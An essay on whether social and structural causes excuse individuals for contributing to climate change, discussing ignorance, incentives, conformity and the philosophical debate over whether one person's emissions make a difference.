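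Even if a social explanation is no excuse, people may treat it as one. Miller, Gordon and Buddie (1999), in *Accounting for Evil and Cruelty*, looked for this effect in three exploratory studies. Some participants explained why people had done something harmful before judging their culpability, while others judged first. Those who explained first were more lenient. The team also had participants read a researcher's explanation that appealed either to the wrongdoer's situation or to his character. Those who read the situational explanation thought the researcher was more inclined to let the wrongdoer off but, as Pleasants reports, they did not become more lenient themselves.

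That last result may only slightly reassure people who fear that the public will stop blaming anyone once it hears about systemic causes, because the participants had only a few minutes with the explanation. Pleasants has taught a course on the Holocaust and genocide for many years, and estimates that about half his students come to prefer social explanations. These students also tend to be more forgiving of the perpetrators. Miller has suggested that prior attitudes explain this kind of pattern, because people who don't want to excuse a wrongdoer resist explanations that seem to excuse him. Pleasants's impression is that at least some students accepted the explanation first and became more lenient as a result. His impression is weak evidence, but a term of reading is a fairer test of how such explanations affect people than a single page is.

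Two experiments in *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* also suggest that explaining a wrong affects moral judgment more than reading about it. In the first, which had 324 students, those who had to explain a company's use of child labour condemned it less than those who only read about it. In the second, which had 101 students, those who had to justify the company's conduct condoned it more than those who had to issue a denial.

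These students were doing something close to a press officer's job, and people who argue for a position often end up half believing it. A historian who attributes child labour to the price of cloth is not arguing on the mill owner's behalf. So the experiments are less relevant to people who read an article on the causes of climate change than to officials who spend years explaining to journalists why their government can't move faster.

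The kind of cause also affects how readily people excuse bad behaviour. In *Explaining away responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) gave college students and suburban residents questionnaires that traced bad behaviour either to a physiological cause, such as a chemical imbalance, or to an experience, such as having abusive parents. Respondents were more willing to excuse people when the cause was physiological. They might be even less willing to excuse someone because of a systemic cause, such as the tax treatment of company cars, than because of a bad childhood. On Morse's view, the respondents were wrong to distinguish the two kinds of cause, unless they assumed that a chemical imbalance weakens self-control more.

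### Whether blame makes people defensive

Many people who want faster action on climate change think blame gets in the way. Paxton and McKeown (2024), in *The climate and ecological crisis*, follow Iris Marion Young in arguing that blame isolates people and keeps them looking at the past, when they need to work together on the future. They want ordinary citizens to take on forward-looking responsibility without seeing themselves as guilty, but they think powerful companies and governments do bear moral responsibility.

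They support this with philosophical argument, but some experimental evidence also suggests that blame can backfire. In a 2013 study by the communication researcher S. Mo Jang, Americans who read about excessive energy use in their own country were less inclined to attribute climate change to human activity than those who read about excessive use in China. Doubting that humans cause climate change is a convenient way to reject blame directed at one's own group.

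People can resist even a request to change their behaviour. In 2020 Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland published an online experiment with 1,915 people, some of whom read messages recommending changes in individual behaviour or new laws. The recommendations about behaviour made people less willing to cut their own emissions and to support candidates who favoured climate action, and lowered their trust in climate scientists. The messages did not accuse people of anything. An accusation might well provoke more resistance, but perhaps people simply dislike advice about how to live, in which case we can learn little about blame from the experiment.

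Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther found in 2016 that emphasising collective responsibility for climate change raised donations to climate causes by about 7 per cent among members of an environmental group and about 50 per cent among the general public. The effects lasted several days. Emphasising personal responsibility did not significantly change donations or people's intentions to reduce their own emissions.

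Jang found that people resisted a charge against their group, while Obradovich and Guenther found that thinking about collective responsibility made people more generous. One possible reason is that Jang's readers could compare their country with a rival, whereas sharing a fault with everyone is less humiliating. The studies also measured different things, and someone can give money to a climate charity without changing their mind about what causes warming. The results on personal responsibility differ too. Palm and colleagues found that messages about individual behaviour did harm, while Obradovich and Guenther found that stressing personal responsibility had no effect. Neither result supports lecturing individuals as a way to cut emissions. But all three studies tested ordinary people, and a minister facing an election or a company facing a boycott has other reasons to respond to blame.

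How people react may also depend on who is blaming them. In *Blame's Topography*, Reis-Dennis (2025) imagines newlyweds who agree to write half the thank-you notes each. Months later, neither has started. The husband can correctly judge that they have both behaved badly, but if he looks down on his wife for it, he is mistaken, because he is no better than she is. A politician who flies to a summit by private jet and tells holidaymakers to take the train is in a worse position than the husband. The holidaymakers have good reason to resent the lecture, even if they should have taken the train.

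## Excuses that social conditions can supply

A social structure can excuse people by keeping them ignorant, leaving them without a decent alternative or making it very expensive to do the right thing, but not merely by causing what they do. Philosophers disagree more about whether it can also excuse people by making a wrong look normal.

Social conditions give some people much better excuses than others, even when all of them can truthfully say that the system encouraged what they did. For example, a warehouse worker drives twelve miles to work because no bus goes there. A consultant flies thirty times a year, mostly for weekends away. A legislator votes against a carbon tax she thinks is right because she is afraid of losing her seat. An oil executive has read his own scientists' forecasts of global warming and pays for a campaign that casts doubt on them.

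### Ignorance

Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known better. It is hard to decide what someone could have known, a problem Robichaud (2016) takes up in *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* Säde Hormio, in *Who has a moral responsibility to slow climate change?*, says that people who lived through the Industrial Revolution were completely ignorant of climate change because they lacked the concepts needed to understand it. They can't be blamed for that, but someone who lacks those concepts today because he never bothered to learn them may be to blame, especially if his job required him to find out. Karyn Freedman argues in *Knowing Better* that people who benefit from not knowing something can be culpable even if they did not deliberately avoid it, as long as the facts are easy to know. So the consultant may be at fault even if he has never deliberately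 avoided articles about aviation.

Many writers say ignorance stopped being an excuse in 1990, when the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment. According to the Prindle Institute's *Climate Change and the Defense of Ignorance*, countries and companies often plead ignorance for what they emitted before then. But the same cutoff can hardly apply to everyone. Hormio agrees with the political theorist Steve Vanderheiden that it is a mistake to hold untrained individuals to the same standard as states, which have the staff and the duty to follow environmental threats. Wündisch (2017), in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Individual Excusable Ignorance after 1990*, argues that individuals, unlike governments, may have this excuse well into the future, even if they are highly educated and have access to all the reports.

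Ignorance is easier to believe about the details than about the main point. Hormio cites American research suggesting that most people do not realise carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A man who thinks the damage from his flight will fade in a few years underestimates the harm he is doing, and we should blame him somewhat less. But he can know that flying adds to dangerous warming without knowing how long the gas lasts, just as someone who fires a rifle over a hedge into a park can know that he shouldn't without knowing its exact range.

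Ignorance does not excuse the legislator, because she has advisers to tell her what she doesn't know and already thinks the tax is right. It is an even weaker excuse for the executive.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

The executive in the example is invented, but one real company, ExxonMobil, has an unusually full record. In 1957 scientists at Humble Oil, now part of ExxonMobil, published a study of how carbon from fossil fuels was building up in the air and the sea. In 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon, briefed its top managers on the greenhouse effect. In 1978 he wrote that the world might have only five to ten years before it faced hard decisions about energy.

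In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that ExxonMobil's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. They judged 63 to 83 per cent of the projections accurate. On average, the company's scientists had forecast about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to the actual rate. They had also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years.

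In public the company sounded much less sure. In 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an oil conference in Beijing that the earth was cooler than twenty years before. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertisement in the *New York Times* titled "Unsettled Science". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, calculated that the company gave nearly $16 million between 1998 and 2005 to 43 organisations that spread doubt about climate science.

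ExxonMobil says that people who accuse it of hiding what it knew are wrong. Its scientists did publish much of their work in journals, so "hiding" is not quite accurate, but far fewer people read atmospheric science journals than read the *New York Times*. The record does not show what each employee knew. A refinery manager in 1985 may have known no more than his neighbours, but an executive who had read the forecasts and paid to spread doubt about climate change could not claim ignorance.

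In her dissertation, *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (2017), Hormio points out that institutions affect what people know, and that this can excuse them. So a campaign to manufacture doubt about climate science can give its readers an excuse that the people who paid for it do not have. A retired teacher who believed an advertisement from such a campaign in 2000 had a fairly good excuse for thinking the science was unsettled. Her excuse would be worse if she went on thinking so for another twenty years, whatever evidence she came across. A legislator who relied on the same advertisement would have had a poor excuse from the start, because she could have asked the National Academy of Sciences.

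### No reasonable alternative

David Botting notes in *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions* (2015) that the excuses Strawson discussed include "They gave me no choice". People who say this usually had a choice. The warehouse worker could quit his job or walk four hours each way, but no one could fairly expect him to do either.

Hormio thinks relatively wealthy people have a duty not to increase the risk of serious harm to others, at least when they can avoid doing so without significant sacrifice. She applies this to luxury emissions and to the choices that the available infrastructure leaves open. By this standard, the worker's commute may not be wrong, in which case he needs no excuse for it. But the lack of a bus does not explain why he drives a three-tonne pickup if he could have bought a small car for less.

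The consultant could take the train to most of the places he visits, or go less often. If one of his thirty flights was to see his dying father, nobody should reproach him for that one, but that reason does not excuse the other twenty-nine.

The executive may say that his customers have no alternative either. This is often true, and it is a serious argument for continuing to sell petrol while people still need it to get to work. But it does not excuse a campaign to persuade them that petrol is harmless, because the warehouse worker needed only the petrol. If anything, the campaign helped to delay the bus service that would have given him an alternative.

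### Heavy costs and incentives

The legislator could vote for the tax, so her excuse has to be that doing so would demand too great a sacrifice. If a gang had threatened to kill her children, hardly anyone would blame her for voting no. Losing her seat would be a real loss, but many people lose their jobs without having done anything wrong, and she took a job in which doing right sometimes loses votes. Similarly, a firefighter can't use the heat as an excuse for refusing to enter an ordinary burning house, because facing it is part of his job.

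Scientists have had a similar argument about their own careers. Journals prefer striking results, and universities hire people who publish a lot, so researchers may run many analyses and report only the ones that worked, a practice called p-hacking. In *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (2018), the psychologist Tal Yarkoni complained that colleagues who knew their methods were misleading shrugged and blamed "the incentives".

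Yarkoni objects that one can excuse anything this way. When the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel confessed to fabricating the data in more than fifty publications, he blamed "the pressure to score, to publish". His colleagues did not accept this, since they faced the same pressure and had not invented any data. Yarkoni thinks they were right, but that they can no longer use incentives to excuse their own lesser wrongs, because if they can resist the temptation to fabricate data, incentives do not force them to commit those wrongs either.

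This shows that incentives alone are not enough to excuse someone, though they may still partly excuse them. The smaller the wrong, the less pressure is needed to excuse it. Social pressure did very little to excuse the German police, but being late for a job interview partly excuses a driver who exceeds the speed limit by three miles an hour.

Yarkoni also doubts that the pressure is as strong as people say. He suggests that a graduate student who cuts corners might raise her chance of a permanent research post from 7 to 11 per cent, and will probably have to leave academia anyway. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the essay on the forum LessWrong in a discussion titled *Tal Yarkoni*, guessed that among people who do become professors, following the incentives might have raised their chances from 20 to 80 per cent. He accepted that the average gain was probably small, but said it was hard for a student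 to tell which group she was in. Neither had data, but both considered how much a person would lose by doing the right thing, which people who blame incentives often fail to ask. The legislator should be able to find out. If her party's polling shows that the tax would lose her two points and she won by twenty, she is mistaken about the threat or is using it as an excuse.

Shah's main objection is that people face far too many bad incentives to resist them all. He thinks they should go along with most of them and choose a few areas to try to change. He also thinks it is unfair to blame people for following a norm that almost everyone follows. In his example, a town has a law against smoking cannabis that nobody enforces and everyone breaks. Perhaps the town could get the law repealed if everyone stopped smoking for a while, but that does not make each smoker a traitor to the cause. He adds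 that he is not recommending p-hacking.

He is right that there is a limit to how much a person can be asked to sacrifice in total. Someone who refused every product, job and bank account with a link to fossil fuels would have little time left for anything else, including climate politics. But that limit does not show that any particular sacrifice was too much to ask. Similarly, nobody can give to every good cause, but a rich man who gives to none still needs to justify that choice.

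It also matters which incentives people choose to resist. One commenter who largely agreed with Shah made exceptions for institutions that handle highly dangerous technologies and for those meant to find the truth, where bad incentives do more damage. A similar exception seems right for lawmaking. The legislator can be forgiven for flying to a conference she would rather have skipped, since her courage is limited and is much better used in a vote on a national carbon tax.

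The legislator might reply that she has to keep her seat to do good later. Yarkoni had heard this from at least half a dozen young researchers who promised to behave better once their careers were secure, and as far as he knew, none of them had followed through in a meaningful way. Shah entirely agreed with him on this point. The legislator will always have another election to win, just as researchers always have another grant to win. Occasionally her reply is a good one. If voting no today wins her the votes for a stronger bill next month, she may be doing the right thing, but she should be able to say which bill.

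The opposite mistake is to condemn one person and ignore the incentives. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman complained that an investigation limited to its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, would let off the people who had created and endorsed the system he worked in. Hoffman also thought such fraud was normal in the industry, though that would not make it less dishonest. But he was right that someone has to create incentives. An oil company that pays for advertisements against every supporter of a carbon tax gives legislators an incentive not to support it. A legislator's fear of those advertisements may reduce her blame a little, but the company's executive can hardly use the pressure as an excuse, since he paid for it.

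### Wrongs that look normal

People can also know all the facts about a practice and fail to see that it is wrong, because everyone around them does it. Cheshire Calhoun discussed this problem in connection with sexism in *Responsibility and reproach* (1989). Feminists had identified many oppressive customs, but the people who followed them were mostly ordinary men who had never heard the customs criticised. She concluded that such people are not blameworthy for taking part, but that it can be reasonable to reproach them anyway.

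Calhoun's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of moral context, which Kathryn Norlock explains in a review of Calhoun's book *Moral Aims*. In a normal context, people mostly agree on the moral rules and reason about them in similar ways, so they can usually tell right from wrong. In an abnormal context, only a minority has noticed that a common practice is wrong. Excusing a thief in a normal context does not suggest that theft is acceptable, because everyone knows it isn't. But Calhoun thought that excusing people in an abnormal context sounds like permission and makes the practice look impossible to change, as Question Journal's *Should we blame wrongdoers who are merely conforming to widespread social practices?* (2019) explains. Reproach can teach people that the practice is wrong and give them a motive to stop. It also treats them as people who can rise above their upbringing.

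Reproaching someone who does not deserve blame can be honest, because what he did can be wrong even if he had an excuse. But it could be dishonest to tell him that he is a bad person.

Sam Krawec's *Relating Responsibly* (2014) sets out an awkward consequence of the view: reproach in an abnormal context is either justified or useful but not both, because people who knew better have little to learn from it and people who didn't know better don't deserve it. But reproach can be both, since a crowd outside the legislator's office might change her vote even though she already knows she ought to vote for the tax. Krawec's own objection, which draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is that blame responds to attitudes that damage our relationships, and a sexist joke can reveal such an attitude even if the man who tells it sees nothing wrong with it. That may be true of some jokes, but a man who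 calls his secretary "love" because everyone in the office does has revealed much less about himself.

Michele Moody-Adams is harder on people who follow custom. In a 1994 paper she rejected the idea that a culture can make its members unable to know that a practice is wrong. She argued that anyone who can say "slavery is right" can also form the thought that it isn't, and can ask which is true. She thought much so-called cultural ignorance is *affected ignorance*, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. Her examples include a banker who refuses to hear how his bank makes its profits and a mother who never asks how her son can afford the expensive presents he gives her. She also argued that customs survive only because individuals keep them going, so we cannot blame the culture instead of those individuals.

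The examples of the banker and the mother are convincing because both have some idea of what they would find out if they asked. Paul Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, doubts that this is true of everyone who accepts a bad custom. Aristotle had every reason not to question slavery, but he did examine it, and still concluded that some forms of it were natural. Benson thinks Aristotle is at least as likely to have been unable to see the wrong as to have clung to a convenient belief. Free men like him saw little of what slaves could do, partly because slavery hid it. The case is clearer still for a man born into slavery, who might have accepted it as a fact of life even though he gained nothing from it. For Benson, the question is whether we can fairly expect someone to know better, and it would be unfair to expect this of the slave even if he could in principle have worked out that slavery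 was wrong.

Benson's test is better than asking whether someone was strictly able to know, because it lets us consider how hard it would have been to find out. Hearing other people object makes it easier. In Botting's account of the debate, Tracy Isaacs recommends talking to people who follow a bad custom, and counts their ignorance as affected only if they ignore the evidence she offers them. Pleasants, in an earlier paper than the one on the German police, also stresses the role of dissenters, but he thinks people may remain blameless after hearing them, since serious people disagree about moral questions. This seems right about someone who has listened to the critics and has an answer, but moral disagreement is a poor excuse for someone who has deliberately avoided hearing them.

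The consultant's father probably heard no moral criticism of flying when he took his family to Spain in 1975. The consultant must have heard some, because Swedes have been talking about *flygskam*, or flight shame, since about 2018. He is a little like Aristotle if he has thought about the criticism and sincerely believes that his flights are harmless, but more like the banker if he changes the subject whenever his niece mentions it.

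The same flight can therefore be blameless in 1975, partly excusable in 1995 and hard to excuse in 2026. Ignorance also stops being an excuse earlier for some people than for others, since Exxon's managers had heard of the danger long before most motorists. The warehouse worker's excuse is the lack of a bus, so it doesn't weaken as knowledge spreads, and it may last for the rest of his working life if nobody provides a bus service.

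## Blame when one person's act makes no difference

A person with none of these excuses may still say that he emits too little to hurt anyone. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the best-known case for this view in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), where he argued that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to cut their emissions. In his example, a man drives a gas-guzzling sport utility vehicle on a Sunday afternoon only because he enjoys it.

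### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the objection that the drive harms people by contributing to global warming. He argues that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will continue if the man stays at home and would never have begun if he were the only driver. The Blog of the APA's *climate change and individual responsibility* (2016) applies the same test to a single victim. If a flood badly injures someone thirty-five years from now, we cannot say that this man's emissions were necessary for that to happen.

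Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that some acts cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose it takes three people to push a car off a cliff with someone inside, and five are already pushing. A sixth person who joins in helps to kill the passenger. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks we count him as a cause because he intends the harm and is doing something unusual, neither of which is true of the Sunday driver. A lecturer's notes on the paper, *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, give a good counterexample to the claim about intention. The sixth person might be pushing for the exercise, knowing what will happen to the passenger, and we would still hold him responsible.

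Sinnott-Armstrong also rejects other principles. One forbids joining a group whose acts together do harm. But if everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, he thinks it isn't wrong for one more person to talk loudly too. Another forbids whatever would be disastrous if everyone did it, but it would be disastrous if nobody had children, and people who choose to have none do no wrong. A third forbids whatever ought to be illegal, but someone who thinks the petrol tax should be higher doesn't have to send the Treasury the difference.

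He does not think the drive is admirable. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong defend the same view against later critics in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018). They concede that staying at home "may well be optimal or virtuous" and deny only that morality requires it (quoted in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'*, 2018).

Sinnott-Armstrong places the main duty on governments. If a bridge is unsafe, the government ought to repair it. If it doesn't, you should press it to act, but you needn't fill a crack yourself, even though the bridge would be safe if everyone filled one. Similarly, he thinks it better to enjoy your Sunday drive while campaigning for a law against such drives than to stay at home and do nothing else.

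The lecturer's notes point out that one letter to a legislator is about as unlikely to change the climate as one drive. If having no effect excuses the driver, it also seems to excuse the citizen who never writes. Sinnott-Armstrong therefore needs to explain why small political contributions matter when small emissions don't.

### A thousand torturers

Derek Parfit invented the most famous thought experiment against ignoring small effects in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns that victim's switch a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference a single turn makes, but a thousand turns take him from mild to severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns all thousand victims' switches once.

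Each torturer used to make 1,000 turns on one machine, and he now makes one turn on each of 1,000 machines. Either way, the torturers make a million turns in total and each victim suffers a thousand. Yet each torturer can now truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. If effects too small to notice could never make an act wrong, none of these torturers would be acting wrongly, which is absurd.

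Parfit concluded that pain can get worse by amounts too small for the sufferer to notice, so each torturer inflicts as much suffering as before, spread over more people. If pain could not get worse unnoticed, the pain after one turn would be no worse than after none, the pain after two no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand, so severe pain would be no worse than mild pain.

Parfit also suggested a different explanation, that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group who together cause great suffering. He withdrew it four years later in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). The draft imagines a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday, when a flash of lightning has already half-primed the machines. If the nephew presses the button, he has no fellow torturers that day, but he does to the victims exactly what he would have done on a working day. Parfit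 could not see why it should matter whether other people or the weather had done the rest.

Since torturers deserve blame for other reasons, he also replaced them with motorists in a city like Los Angeles who fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Many people suffer from the smog, though no single motorist makes a perceptible difference to anyone. A motorist who knows this and could easily afford the repair seems to deserve some blame. The Sunday driver is in a similar position, but we can't say how much blame he deserves without knowing how much harm he does. Harm spread thinly across many people can still be serious. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* suggests that someone about to inflict tiny harms on enough people may sometimes be liable to be killed in their defence.

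### The firing squad

A firing squad is the simplest counterexample to the premise that people are at fault for an outcome only if their own act made a difference to it. Suppose eight soldiers shoot an innocent prisoner, and any one of the bullets would have killed him. He would still have died if any one soldier had not fired, so the premise implies that none of the eight is at fault for his death.

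In the 1988 draft, Parfit says blame depends on what each person intended and had reason to believe, whether or not his bullet was needed. If two men happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment, each has attempted murder and deserves as much blame as a successful murderer. (Parfit doubted that anyone deserves anything, so he meant this as a claim about what people would deserve if desert existed.) If they agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. A soldier in a firing squad may have made no such agreement. He still ought to refuse to fire if there is the slightest chance that the others will refuse too, because refusing cannot make things worse for the prisoner and will save him if they all refuse.

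The soldier who is certain that the others will fire is harder to judge. Parfit thought that the soldier's blame might depend on his motive, which could be obedience or a wish to spare his comrades the thought that they had done the killing. Wanting to spare them is a better motive than enjoying the killing.

The firing squad example refutes the premise, but it is a poor model of climate change. A squad can kill a prisoner only once, so extra bullets do no further harm, whereas extra emissions do. Parfit's water-cart example shows the difference. A thousand men lie wounded and thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will be shared among the men. Each pint gives every man another drop unless the cart is already full, in which case the pint spills. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) likewise distinguish drops in the ocean from overkill. Each tonne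 of CO2 warms the atmosphere a little more, however much is already there, so the Sunday driver cannot say that his emissions are surplus.

### Small chances of great harm

Shelly Kagan's 2011 paper *Do I Make a Difference?* deals with acts that usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. If you buy one chicken, there are 24 chances in 25 that you change nothing. There is also one chance in 25 that yours is the sale that triggers a new order, and 25 more chickens die. The expected harm is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability:

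1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

So unless you know how many he has sold, you should treat buying a chicken as if it killed one.

Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and wholesalers may not notice a small change in orders. If the chance of triggering an order for another crate of 25 chickens is really 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 25/1,000, or one-fortieth of a chicken. We can't assume that one purchase does the average amount of harm, particularly if we have reason to think sales are far from a threshold.

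This is a serious objection to some calculations, but slack has limits. A butcher's orders must match his sales in the long run, so if he adjusts them less often, each adjustment must be bigger. The objection also applies better to an airline passenger than to the Sunday driver. A plane may fly with or without the passenger, and the airline will add or cancel flights only if bookings change enough. The driver burns the petrol himself. If he had not bought it, the price of petrol might have fallen very slightly and others might have bought a little more, but they would probably not have burned as much as he did.

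Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong base another objection on the "fiendish complexity" of the routes from emissions to extreme weather. A Sunday drive might cause a storm in 2060, or it might prevent one. Cullity (2015), in *Acts, Omissions, Emissions*, answers that a warmer world has more extreme weather events, so an extra emission is more likely to cause one than to prevent one. Not knowing which effect a particular drive will have is no reason to treat the two as equally likely.

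The same reasoning helps Sinnott-Armstrong argue for political action. Parfit calculated in 1984 that if a voter had one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote was twice the benefit to an average American, which is a good reason to vote. But if Sinnott-Armstrong counts tiny chances in favour of voting, he must also count them against driving.

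### What one person's emissions do

In 2011 John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. He put the American's share of current and near-term emissions at about one two-billionth and assumed that those emissions would harm at least four billion people over the next thousand years, which gives an average of at least two people per American. This average measures one person's effect only if each extra tonne does about as much harm as the tonnes before it.

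R. Daniel Bressler's 2021 study of the "mortality cost of carbon" avoids this problem by comparing modelled futures with and without extra emissions. He found that emitting an extra 4,434 tonnes of CO2 in 2020 would cause one death by 2100. About three and a half Americans emit that much over their lifetimes. Bressler counted only deaths from changes in temperature, leaving out floods, hunger and war, but his main scenario assumes 4.1°C of warming this century. In a 2.4°C scenario, which is closer to current projections, about 9,300 tonnes would cause one death. On these figures, someone who emits ten tonnes a year for sixty years causes between about a sixteenth and a seventh of a death.

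A newer estimate, published by Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt in 2023, is one death for every 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned, or about 3,700 tonnes of CO2. This is close to Bressler's higher figure, but the method is much rougher. They divide a billion deaths, the toll they think plausible for about 2°C of warming, by the trillion tonnes of carbon that would cause that warming.

John Broome's estimate is far lower. According to Cullity, it implies that a year of one person's emissions shortens other people's lives by two or three days in total. For a 25-mile drive that emits 14 kilograms of CO2, Nolt's figures imply about six hours of serious harm. Bressler's higher figure implies about fifty minutes of lost life, if each death takes away thirty years of life, and Broome's implies about five minutes, if a person emits ten tonnes a year. The estimates differ widely, but they all imply that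 the drive does some harm.

The estimated harm is greater for habits. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, put a flight from Munich to Paris at 180 kilograms of CO2 per passenger. If each of the consultant's thirty flights a year added that much, over thirty years he would emit 162 tonnes and cause between a fifty-eighth and a twenty-seventh of a death. Most people would condemn a man who took that kind of risk with a stranger's life to have weekends away.

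Expected harm therefore supports the kind of blame we give to reckless people who happen to cause no harm. It supports more blame for the consultant than for the Sunday driver, and none for people who could not have known about the risk. Cullity is less sure that it makes anyone's emissions wrong. He points out that background noise makes violence slightly more likely, but nobody thinks you act wrongly by failing to be quieter. Emissions probably do more harm than noise, and the harm they do through storms does not depend on an attacker's choice. Still, Cullity does not know how to weigh the expected harm against the burden of avoiding it and how remote the driver's contribution is.

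Offsetting emissions may cost little. Cullity cites a price of $550 for 25 tonnes, or $22 a tonne, so the Sunday driver could offset his trip for 31 cents. This assumes that the offset works, and many don't. Even if it does, preventing one death this way costs about $100,000 on Bressler's higher figure, while charity evaluators think the best health charities can save a life for around $5,000. Someone who cared only about results might keep driving and give the money to one of those charities. We can insist that he deal with his own emissions first only if we think harming people is worse than failing to help them, a view that most of us hold but that these calculations don't establish.

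### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky argues that we can have a reason to act even if our act really makes no difference. Kagan had claimed that there must be a threshold in cases like the torturers', because a victim asked about his pain after every turn would have to change his answer at some point. Nefsky replied in 2011 that "severe pain" may have no sharp boundary, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, it is possible that no single turn of the switch matters, and expected harm cannot explain what is wrong with turning it.

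Her own account, published in 2017, separates helping from making a difference. Your act can help bring about an outcome if it could be part of its cause and if, when you act, the outcome might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way. When you arrive at the water-cart, the men may stay thirsty because too few people add their pints, so your pint is not superfluous. It can help relieve their thirst even if nobody could tell the difference without it, but only if you add it before enough people have poured.

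By this test, cutting one's emissions can still help, since the world may well warm by 2.7°C because too few people and governments cut theirs. It is hard to say why someone should care about being part of the cause if the result will be the same either way. A person with a free afternoon might reasonably prefer to do something that changes the result. Nefsky shows that "it makes no difference" doesn't settle whether to act, and gives people a reason to do their part. That reason might support a duty to help, but it doesn't show that a person who passes up one chance to help deserves blame.

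### Taking part

In his 2000 book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz starts from the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand British and American aircraft attacked the city and about 25,000 people died. Many crews dropped their bombs on streets that were already burning. Kutz thinks that probably no single airman made a difference to the destruction, but that each was still accountable for it.

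He explains this by the fact that each airman intended to do his part in a raid he knew they were carrying out together. Under Kutz's principle, someone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference he makes. Kutz calls the habit of considering only one's own separate effects "ethical solipsism", as Sandberg notes.

This principle supports blame, even severe blame, for people who knowingly work together on something wrong. If an oil company runs a campaign to mislead the public about climate change, the copywriter cannot excuse herself by saying that someone else would have written the same advertisement. But motorists in a traffic jam are not carrying out a plan. Kutz recognised this problem and suggested that people who pollute separately may still be accountable because they share a way of life that does the damage, though that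 is a much weaker connection than flying in the same raid.

Cullity examines the connection by comparing the driver with people who join in group violence. Suppose a gang drags a man into a building to beat him, and you agree to guard the door. Your guarding makes no difference, because no police come and someone else would have taken your place. The victim can still ask why you joined in the assault. He could ask the same of someone who ran along with a rioting mob and broke nothing, even if the mob had no leader or plan. But Cullity thinks the driver is more like someone caught up in a riot on the street, because he has neither joined a common plan nor sided with destruction.

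Cullity also asks whether what we ought to do together gives each of us a duty. If eight people on a beach could row a lifeboat out to a drowning man, they ought to do it, and anyone who leaves the work to the other seven acts wrongly, even if they can manage without him. But if the other seven won't row, the eighth has no duty to get into the boat alone and row in a circle. Cullity compares cutting your emissions by yourself to rowing alone.

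Cullity takes seriously a reply based on fairness. If many people need saving but there are only enough willing rowers for one boat, you should still help row it. Similarly, many people already live carbon-neutral lives, and together they may prevent some deaths at a sacrifice they can easily bear. You may be treating them unfairly if you leave the work to them. Cullity adds that being in a large group doesn't reduce what each member should be willing to do. If twenty swimmers can rescue someone in relays, each should be willing to swim as far as he safely can, not just a twentieth of that distance. Cullity calls this the strongest argument he considers, but he cannot show that it succeeds because he doesn't know how to weigh the benefit against the sacrifice and the remoteness of the contribution.

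If the argument succeeds, it supports a duty to join in, and a person can deserve blame for shirking that duty without deserving blame for the floods. The duty would depend on what other people do. Cullity thinks littering is wrong because many people keep up an expectation against it, and someone who litters leaves that effort to them. Frivolous flying could become unfair in the same way in a country where most people had given it up.

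### Needless contributions

Sinnott-Armstrong chose a pointless drive so that nobody could defend it by pointing to its benefits, but this choice also allows an argument against him. Suppose there is some moral reason not to emit, however slight, and no moral reason to take the drive. If we ought to do what the balance of moral reasons favours, then the drive is wrong. On this argument, the warehouse worker's commute need not be wrong, even if it emits more, because he has to feed his family.

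Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, considers a problem for people who want to condemn joyrides without condemning necessary emissions. He quotes Broome's view that "every bit of emission that you do cause is harmful". If that is right, a family that burns fuel to cook dinner is also harming people, and need does not always justify harming strangers. Vance thinks we can defend such emissions more easily if a single person's emissions make no difference. But then the joyride must be wrong for some reason other than the harm it does, such as that the driver is needlessly taking part in what a harmful group does.

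The argument from needlessness works only if there is a moral reason against the drive, and the clearest one is expected harm. But appealing to expected harm may forbid too much. Nearly every pleasure carries some tiny risk to someone, and a man who drives to the beach with his children has a reason that seems to count for something. The argument is most convincing when the driver could have had almost as much fun in a smaller car, and even then he deserves only a little blame.

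### What people do when someone else will do it anyway

People often justify what they do by saying that it makes no difference. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told MPs that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily take its place. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company's losses, said that the company would have replaced him if he had refused. He added that this didn't excuse what he did, just as it wouldn't excuse murder.

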